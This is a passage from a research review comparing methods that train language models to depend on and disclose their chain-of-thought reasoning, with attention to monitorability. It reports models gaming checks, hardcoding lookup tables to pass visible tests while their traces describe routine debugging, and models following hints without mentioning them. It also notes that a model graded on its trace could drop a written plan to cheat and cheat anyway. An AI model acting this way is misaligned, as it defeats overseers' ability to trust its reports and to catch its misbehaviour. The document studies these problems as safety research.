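The argument is that editing the trace does not change S, so the model relies on S equally before and after the edit. The KL term therefore has no gradient with respect to S. Only the task loss trains the shortcut parameters, while the KL term strengthens the parameters that process the trace.

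But training adjusts the model's weights, not its input features, and a language model doesn't keep separate weights for shortcuts and traces. In a toy model with one shared weight, w, the question contributes 1 in favour of the answer 12, and the trace contributes 2 if it is sound or −2 if it is broken. The model multiplies the sum of the two contributions by w to get a score, z, and converts z into the probability of answering 12 with 1 / (1 + e^−z).

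| w | Score (sound, broken) | Probability of 12 (sound, broken) | KL divergence | Question's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −1 | 0.953, 0.269 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 2 | 6, −2 | 0.998, 0.119 | 2.10 | 2 |

Doubling w almost doubles the KL reward, so the KL term pushes w up. But doubling w doubles the contributions of both the trace and the question, so the trace still counts for only twice as much as the question.

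The assumption of equal reliance also fails in the toy model. At w = 1, the probability of 12 rises with the question's contribution at a rate of 0.045 with the sound trace and 0.197 with the broken one.

The error detector is a counterexample to the theorem's conclusion, because it has the same loss as the faithful model at every λ but gets all its correct answers from the question. If the question gives Jessie 30 dollars while the trace still contains "20 − 8 = 12", the detector answers 22. The main experiments also may not meet the theorem's condition on coverage, because the warm start seems to leave the KL term active in less than a third of the training steps.

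Akter and colleagues describe their theory as "principled motivation for CSR rather than formal guarantees in practice" because it assumes ideal conditions, though they also call the second theorem a "formal guarantee". Their caveat about ideal conditions is fair but too mild, since both arguments fail even under those conditions.

They also checked their assumptions by annotating 200 traces per dataset by hand. They judged 85.2% of the operators their method found on GSM8K, and 71.4% on PubMedQA, to be genuine causes of the answer. But someone reading a trace can judge only whether an operator matters to the written argument, not whether the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this gap between plausibility and faithfulness.

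### Other ways to fail

Akter and colleagues analysed 2,847 failures and attribute the largest share, 32.1%, to *shortcut exploitation*, where the model keeps relying on a spurious pattern despite the edits. Their results therefore include the behaviour that the second theorem rules out. An error detector would probably not appear among these failures, because its answer changes whenever the trace breaks.

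The table lists the signs of five other problems. Most of the rates are shares of test examples, but the last is a share of failures.

| Problem | Sign | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to particular operators | The answer changes after an irrelevant sign flips, but not after a number is wrong | Edits hit irrelevant operators in 15.2% of GSM8K and 18.9% of HotpotQA examples |
| Redundant reasoning paths | The answer changes only after every route breaks | 4.7% on GSM8K, 7.3% on HotpotQA |
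| More than eight steps | Late errors change the answer but early ones don't | No figure |
| Incoherent original trace | The answer was right although the model's own trace was wrong | 1.8% on GSM8K, 2.6% on HotpotQA; 8–12% in training |
| Collapse into arbitrary answers | Different edits lead to the same answer, or to nonsense | 8.7% of failures |

Redundant paths to an answer aren't really a fault in the model. If the crayon trace also subtracts 2 dollars four times, it still contains a valid way to reach 12 after an edit breaks "20 − 8". Akter and colleagues raised COS by 4.2 points on such traces by editing two or three operators together.

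The paper attributes the weaker results on long chains to dilution, since one edit is a small part of a long trace. But after an early edit, the later steps still contain results computed from the original value, which would also weaken the results on long chains. Recomputing those steps from the edited value would distinguish the two explanations. GSM8K's problems are designed to take two to eight steps, so the main arithmetic results hardly test longer chains, and current reasoning models often write much longer traces.

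Only about 24 questions in the GSM8K test have incoherent traces, too few to conclude much from that group's COS of 31.2. These traces are still useful because they contain the model's own errors. If the model answers correctly after an incoherent trace, it has either repaired the error or bypassed it.

The figure for collapse probably includes only cases in which the model produced visibly degenerate output. A model that answers 7 after every edit has also collapsed, but it gets a perfect COS.

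In another 19.3% of failures, the edit turned the trace into nonsense and the model dismissed it. Some of these may not be failures, since users would want a model to dismiss nonsense and answer correctly.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

A model could pass all these tests even if its trace leaves out what shaped it. For example, if the Stanford professor's remark biases the trace towards C but the trace never mentions it, editing the trace will still change the answer, even though the model would have answered B without the remark.

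In Macar and colleagues' 2025 experiment with copied traces, the traces passed on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's results also suggest that this can happen.

CSR could strengthen this kind of bias. Drawing directly on the question can partly offset a slanted trace, and training the model to depend more on the trace would weaken that effect. This is speculative, since the CSR experiments didn't include hints.

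Disclosure is hard to teach even when training rewards it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the gains on cues that persuade a model to choose an answer didn't carry over to cues that dissuade it from one. A hint against option B might produce a trace that never discusses B, and editing its steps wouldn't reveal the omission.

To find such influences, a tester has to change the question as well as the trace. One way is to collect traces written with and without the hint, then pair each trace with both versions of the question. The hint acted through the trace if the answer varies with the trace, and directly if the answer varies with the question. A reader still has to check whether the trace mentions the hint.

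### Training on traces that people monitor

Omissions matter most when developers read traces to catch misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, but changes in training may undermine it. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that intends to cheat is easier to catch if it writes down its intention.

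InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proposed making the ability to monitor models the main criterion for letting them pass a first capability limit. The company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

If an automated grader reads the trace and marks down plans to cheat, the model can improve its score by leaving out the plan and cheating anyway. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, therefore recommend that automated graders not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

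It isn't obvious whether CSR would break this rule. Its verifier is an automated program that checks the trace and determines whether the KL term applies. But the loss scores only the answer, so the model gets no direct reward for leaving anything out of the trace.

The argument for using CSR on monitored traces is that a trace is more informative if the model needs it. A model will do worse if it stops writing out its plan, unless it has a shortcut that lets it do the task without the plan. CSR might remove that shortcut without rewarding any particular wording.

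Using CSR has risks. Training the answer may also change the trace, because the same weights produce both. A developer could also easily put direct pressure on the trace by accident. If they used CSR's reward in reinforcement learning and applied it to the whole response, training would favour whichever traces earned the most reward. And if CSR produced an error detector, the developer would have taken these risks without making the trace more informative.

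OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for some recent models, and presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This is some reassurance about accidental exposure, but CSR would deliberately change how the model uses its trace.

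A developer could test this directly by training one copy of a model with ordinary fine-tuning and another with CSR, then comparing how much misbehaviour a monitor catches in each. Akter and colleagues don't report this comparison, though OpenAI has released datasets and code for measuring monitorability, partly so that others can stress-test new training methods. Without the comparison, CSR is much easier to justify for a model that solves maths problems than for an agent whose traces serve as a safeguard.

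## Comparing other ways to train dependence on the trace

CSR gets its training signal by corrupting a trace and checking whether the answer changes. Other researchers have instead replaced steps with irrelevant facts, cut traces short, blocked the answer's access to the question, edited the question, or trained the model's internal states.

### Learning from derailed reasoning

*LIFT*, by Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, is the closest relative of CSR, because it also changes a step of the trace. It has no verifier. For each training question, it works as follows:

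1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. For each step, a program looks for a replacement among about 350,000 statements, made up of facts from Wikidata and simple equations. It finds the cluster of statements most like the step, then takes the *least* similar statement in that cluster.
3. The model rewrites this statement in the style of the original step and continues from there to a new answer.
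4. The program scores the step by how much less likely the original answer has become: s = log p(original answer | question, original trace) − log p(original answer | question, new trace).
5. The program fine-tunes the model on the text that follows the replacement, with more weight on higher scores. If the weight is high enough, it also adds the correct answer at the end.

The program keeps only scores between 0.5 and 8, which mean that the original answer became between 1.6 and about 3,000 times less likely. According to Swaroop and colleagues, a score below 0.5 usually means that the model ignored the replacement or corrected itself, and a score above 8 usually means that the text is incoherent.

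On the crayon problem, the program might replace "20 − 8 = 12" with an unrelated equation, "143 − 61 = 82". If the model then concludes that Jessie has 82 dollars, LIFT trains on that conclusion. If the model instead disregards the unrelated equation and works out 12, the score is near zero and LIFT discards the example. LIFT therefore discards examples in which the model corrects an error, even when it openly points out the mistake.

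The last step of the procedure works against dependence on the trace. Adding the correct answer, 12, to a trace that leads to 82 trains the model to answer correctly in spite of its reasoning, as a shortcut does. Swaroop and colleagues varied the weight on these answers, and the conflict is clear in their results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The score is the average of s over all steps.

| Training | Score | Accuracy (%) |
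|---|---|---|
| LIFT, no weight on correct answers | 3.14 | 39.2 |
| LIFT, half weight | 1.81 | 81.7 |
| LIFT, full weight | 1.33 | 86.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 0.58 | 90 |

The main experiments use the full weight and 1,000 training questions from six datasets. Each cell below shows the result of fine-tuning on answers only, followed by the result of LIFT.

| Model | GSM8K, score | GSM8K, accuracy | SVAMP, score | SVAMP, accuracy | StrategyQA, score | StrategyQA, accuracy |
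|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50 → 41 | 1.04 → 2.01 | 70 → 69 | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77 → 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90 → 87 | 0.54 → 0.98 | 97 → 95 | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87 → 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90 → 90 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 93 → 93 | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87 → 86 |

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy. That seems fair for the two Qwen models, but it is hard to reconcile with Mistral's 9-point drop on GSM8K, which is about 2.8 standard errors on 480 test questions.

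The scores rose in all nine comparisons, but the test uses the same kind of replacement that LIFT trains on. Swaroop and colleagues also ran a more independent test, taken from Lanham and colleagues, that cuts the trace off before each step and involves no planted statement. The cuts lowered the answer's log-probability more after LIFT in all nine comparisons (for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the drop grew from 3.47 to 4.66). This is decent evidence that the model's answers depend more on its traces in general.

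The baseline's training examples contained only final answers, which could teach a model to answer without its trace. Some of LIFT's advantage in these figures may therefore exist because this training made the baseline less dependent on its trace. A comparison with the original models would show how much.

### Rewards for needing the trace and for spelling it out

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This score, or reward, usually depends only on the answer. They defined two more measures and added each to the reward.

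*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the answer's probability changes as the model gets to see more of its own trace. The program cuts the trace after k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. With p_T for the full trace of T tokens,

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between "this answer or another" at the two points. Suppose the probability of 12 on the crayon problem is 0.1 after a quarter of the trace, 0.1 after half, 0.5 after three quarters and 0.9 at the end. The four divergences are 0.368, 0.368, 0.102 and 0, so CIR is about 0.21. A model that is 90% sure of 12 from the first word has a CIR of zero.

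*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether the trace makes sense without the question. GPT-4o-mini receives the trace, with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't. This is a lenient test, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a trace can skip steps and still point to one answer. As printed, the formula would also count two replies of "no answer found" as agreement.

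#### What answer rewards did

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and maths tasks, rewarding only the answer. SR fell on 17 of the tasks and CIR on 19, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Some traces had become empty. A Llama model they trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

They then trained the model to answer without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this made little difference to accuracy (about 5 points on average). On the other tasks, the model did 18 points better with a trace. The low scores therefore mostly reflect tasks where the model did not need written reasoning. A developer who wanted a readable trace on those tasks would have to ask for it in some other way.

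Answer rewards don't always have this effect. Both measures, CIR and SR, rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

#### What the added rewards did

The new reward adds either α · SR or β · CIR to the answer score. To save computation, the program estimates CIR from ten cuts per trace instead of one at every token. A weight of 1 worked best for both terms.

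Adding either reward raised both measures, and final accuracy was about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues confirmed this for the CIR reward with three more training runs, in which accuracy rose more slowly at first but reached a similar level. They lacked the resources to repeat the SR runs, so the accuracy result for SR is less certain. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do at the start.

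A model could game the rewards in different ways. It could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before the test, and SR still improved. CIR has a loophole that is harder to close. A model could work out the answer from the question but give it only when its trace is complete, and it would get the same CIR as a model that needed every step. The CIR reward also raised SR, which is evidence against this explanation because withholding an answer does not require a clearer trace.

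Another remedy was to fine-tune the model on example traces before the ordinary reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues did this on eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, using traces from OpenAI's o3-mini with the answers left out. The figures are approximate final values.

| Example traces | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | somewhat higher |
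| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.5 or more |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | up to 0.63 |

This is the simplest method in the comparison to try. It needs no editor, verifier or new loss, and 64 traces are few enough to write by hand. It also raised accuracy, unlike the added rewards. The improvement in CIR is consistent with the result for process reward models in the CSR experiments.

### Closing the direct route during training

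Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information from the question to reach the answer only through the trace, and they divide this into three requirements:

- The trace is *sufficient* if another model can predict the answer from it. They measure that model's uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when it is certain, 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 for an even choice between two answers.
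- It is *complete* if the question adds nothing more once the trace is known.
- It is *necessary* if the answer changes when the trace does.

They rely mainly on gradients because their KL measures of completeness and necessity proved unreliable. For each token, they calculate how strongly a tiny change to its internal representation would affect the loss on the answer. If these sensitivities add up to 3 for the question, 6 for the trace and 1 for the answer, the question's share is 0.3 and the trace's share is 0.6. Training should lower the question's share and raise the trace's.

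These shares are easier to compute than the effect of a real edit, but they describe only tiny changes. A longer trace also has more tokens to add up, so its share can rise even if no single token matters more to the answer.

#### Four changes to the update

In each round, the model writes its responses with the whole question in view and a program scores them as usual. The methods differ only in the calculation that then adjusts the weights:

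- The *update mask* stops the answer tokens from attending to the question during this calculation.
- The *gradient mask* leaves the calculation as it is, but blocks the part of the correction that would strengthen the answer's direct attention to the question.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the positions in the trace contribute to changes in the weights. The loss on the answer can still improve the model, but only by changing how it processes the trace.
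- *FACT* adds a small disturbance to the model's representation of the question, chosen to do the most harm, so that features of the question become a less reliable guide.

The two masks don't work with the fast attention software developers normally use, and their memory use grows with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues found the masks infeasible for their largest maths experiment, where they tested only CoT Gradient.

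#### Hints, hardcoded answers and maths

The first experiment trained Gemma-3-1B on arithmetic questions with a "Stanford professor" hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. All four changes made it mention the hint much more often. With CoT Gradient, it also answered correctly considerably more often when the hint was wrong.

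To see whether the answer used the hint in the trace, Jia and colleagues altered its value either in the question or in the trace and measured the KL shift in the answer. They combined the two shifts as

(trace shift − question shift) / (trace shift + question shift)

so shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.5. The result became steadily more negative under ordinary training, which means that the question's copy of the hint mattered more. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks, and was less consistent with FACT. This is a direct test of dependence, and a good one, though it needs a trace that contains the hint. Such traces were rare after ordinary training, so the models may not have faced comparable questions.

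The second experiment trained Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty code, and showed them the tests that decided their reward. With every training method, the models soon passed nearly all of these visible tests. But only about 32% of the smaller model's solutions passed a hidden set of tests, because many were lookup tables that listed the right output for each visible test. After ordinary training, the traces almost never mentioned the lookup tables and described routine debugging instead. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the traces show the lookup tables far more often. The gradient mask did not, and none of these methods stopped the models from cheating this way.

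In the third experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition maths without hints, once with CoT Gradient and once with ordinary training, then tested on 1,000 questions with wrong hints planted in them. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on questions without hints, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. But when the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, the hint's value appeared in its trace about 90% of the time, while the ordinary model's rate fell during training.

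This last result is the most impressive of the three because training never rewarded the model for mentioning hints, or even included hints. The method also fits the concern about monitored traces, since no grader reads the trace. The training mainly improved disclosure, which makes it easier to catch a model following a wrong hint but doesn't correct its answer.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

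*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Hase and Potts, edits the question instead of the trace. One round of the method, CST for short, goes like this:

1. A program pairs each question with an altered version. In the main setting, the original contains a cue, such as a user's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the altered version leaves it out.
2. The model answers both, writing a trace for each.
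3. A simulator reads the original question, trace and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the trace fails, the model rewrites it to state openly whether the cue had an influence. It gets up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator.
5. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

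The loss for each pair of traces is

L = −R · log p(good trace and answer) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad trace and answer))

where the weight R is larger if the simulator needed the trace to predict correctly, or if the trace misled it. As printed, the second term can have hardly any effect, because any particular trace of 130 words has a minute probability. Hase and Potts did find that it made little difference whether they multiplied this term by 0.1 or 1.

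#### Results with cues

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models on two-option questions. They measured how well a monitor could tell from the trace whether the cue had changed the answer, using the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(share of real influences caught × share of other cases correctly cleared)

A model that always attributed its answer to the cue would have a G-mean of zero, as would one that never mentioned the cue. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, the share of influences caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. This raised the G-mean from about 34% to 92%.

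Across four datasets, the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points. Instructions alone had much less effect. With the best prompt, which described the test to the model, Qwen3-235B still scored 25 points below CST. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, though in one test on science and engineering questions it fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%.

Rewriting was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, measured by time. gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours with rewriting, but needed more than ten hours with eight sampled traces per question and no rewriting. Rewriting also did better on new cues (81% against 67%) and kept traces at about the same length, while reinforcement learning lengthened them from 137 words to 187.

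Hase and Potts chose the simulator that worked best for reinforcement learning, so this choice didn't bias the comparison against it. But the rewriter is given the cue and instructed to mention its influence, while reinforcement learning can only reward such mentions when the model happens to produce them. This advantage should shrink when nobody knows what the trace left out.

#### Where it stops working

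On general alterations, such as changing "most" to "least", the rewriter succeeded at most 70–80% of the time, and the gains were much smaller. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved just as much without reading the trace, because the model's answers had become more consistent. On MMLU, the simulator got slightly worse.

A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to guess which of six cues to discuss. A trace can't cover every possible change to a question, so CST works best when the relevant influence is already in the model's input.

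Training failed most clearly on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four such cues and tested it on new questions with the same four. It learned the training examples perfectly, yet its G-mean on the test questions rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues in favour of an answer, it rose from 34% to 72%. Even training directly on cues against an answer barely helped, so the problem goes beyond poor transfer between the two types. Hase and Potts suspect that the difficulty is negation, which language models have handled badly in earlier work.

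CST improves disclosure but doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the trace. An admission in the trace may be enough for a monitor to detect sycophancy, but it doesn't guarantee that correcting a step of the trace would correct the answer.

### Training hidden states

A verifier can also shape a network's hidden states, the values inside it, without changing the trace or the question. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to write an explanation followed by a short claim that a program can check. For a piece of code, the claim might be that its running time is O(n²), meaning it grows with the square of the input's length.

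During training, a small classifier averages the hidden states over the explanation and tries to predict the verifier's result. The loss has three parts:

L = L(text) + λ₁ · L(claim) + λ₂ · L(classifier)

The first trains the model to predict the next token, the second to make the right claim, and the third to encode the verifier's result in the hidden states of the explanation. If the classifier can recover the result from those states, the result is *decodable*.

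Decodability was easy to achieve. With small models that judged Go positions, the classifier picked the correct win-probability range out of ten 81.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% without the classifier's loss term. In the code experiment, its average success rate across 12 kinds of claim was 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without that term.

The explanations were less accurate. For a selection sort, a standard sorting program, the model correctly claimed a running time of O(n²), but its explanation described adding up a list in a single pass and gave O(n). In a controlled rerun with GPT-2, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

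#### Why the text didn't follow

Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that the classifier's loss can't make the text faithful because it scores hidden states rather than words. Increasing the loss's weight from 1 to 10,000 changed nothing, because the classifier was perfect within the first pass through the data and its gradient had shrunk to zero. A pretrained GPT-2 model did no better than one trained from scratch.

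The argument is broadly right but slightly overstated. The classifier uses the same hidden states that produce the next word, so its loss can affect the text, but it doesn't push the text toward agreeing with the verifier.

A bigger problem is the training data. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired each program with an explanation that didn't match it, so the model learned to write unrelated explanations. The experiment shows that a classifier can decode the result even when the accompanying text is false, so the classifier's success isn't enough to establish faithfulness. It doesn't test the method on explanations that match the code, which would be the natural next step.

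Their simplest setting, which used invented states and fixed labels, provides some evidence of dependence. Replacing the explanation's hidden states at the first layer changed the claim in 73–89% of cases after the extra training, compared with 31% without it. Accuracy was 100% either way. An experiment with mathematical proofs is less informative than it looks, because the explanations came from separate pools of positive and negative sentences. The classifier always followed the explanation when the proof contradicted it, but it only had to recognise which pool a sentence came from.

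### Which results can be compared

The table sets the methods beside CSR.

| Method | What changes | Who judges | What training rewards | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | Operators in the trace | Verifier program | Any shift in the answer | Dependence, mainly on similar edits |
| LIFT | One step, replaced by an irrelevant fact | The model's own answer probabilities | Continuing from the replacement, then the correct answer | Dependence |
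| CIR reward | Trace cut short | The model's own answer probabilities | A correct answer that needs the trace | Dependence, and clearer traces |
| SR reward | Question hidden from the judge | GPT-4o-mini | A correct answer and a trace that determines it | Clearer traces, and dependence |
| CoT Gradient | The weight update | Answer checker | A correct answer | Disclosure, and some dependence |
| CST | The question | Simulator model | Traces that predict other answers | Disclosure |
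| Hidden-state training | Nothing in the text | Verifier program and classifier | A decodable verifier result | Neither in the text; dependence in one artificial test |

The measures of dependence have no common scale. COS is a percentage, CIR can't exceed about 0.69, and LIFT's score has no upper limit. CSR and LIFT were both tested on GSM8K, but we can't convert a LIFT score of 1.33 into a COS. That score could mean that every answer became about four times less likely, or that a quarter of them became 200 times less likely and the rest didn't change. LIFT's truncation test and CIR are more alike, since both cut the trace, but LIFT averages log-probabilities over steps and CIR averages a bounded divergence over tokens.

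Disclosure figures are also hard to compare directly. CST's G-mean penalises a model for attributing its answer to a cue that had no effect, whereas Jia and colleagues' 90% counts only cases where the model followed the hint, so a model that mentioned every hint would score 100%.

Changes in accuracy are easier to compare, at least roughly. LIFT's range from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 7, CST usually lowers accuracy by 1 or 2 points, and the CIR reward and CoT Gradient lower it little or not at all in the tests described. But the baselines differ. Yu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues compare their methods with reinforcement learning on the same task, which is the fairest test of what their additions do. LIFT's baseline was trained on answers alone, and CST's had no further training.

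Comparisons within a single set of experiments are the most reliable. They support using rewriting rather than plain reinforcement learning for known cues, CoT Gradient rather than the gradient mask for exposing hardcoded answers, and 64 example traces rather than none for tasks where the trace had become useless. They don't show whether CST is better than CoT Gradient, or whether LIFT is better than CSR.

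LIFT's score and CIR share CSR's weakness of not measuring whether the new answer follows from the changed trace.
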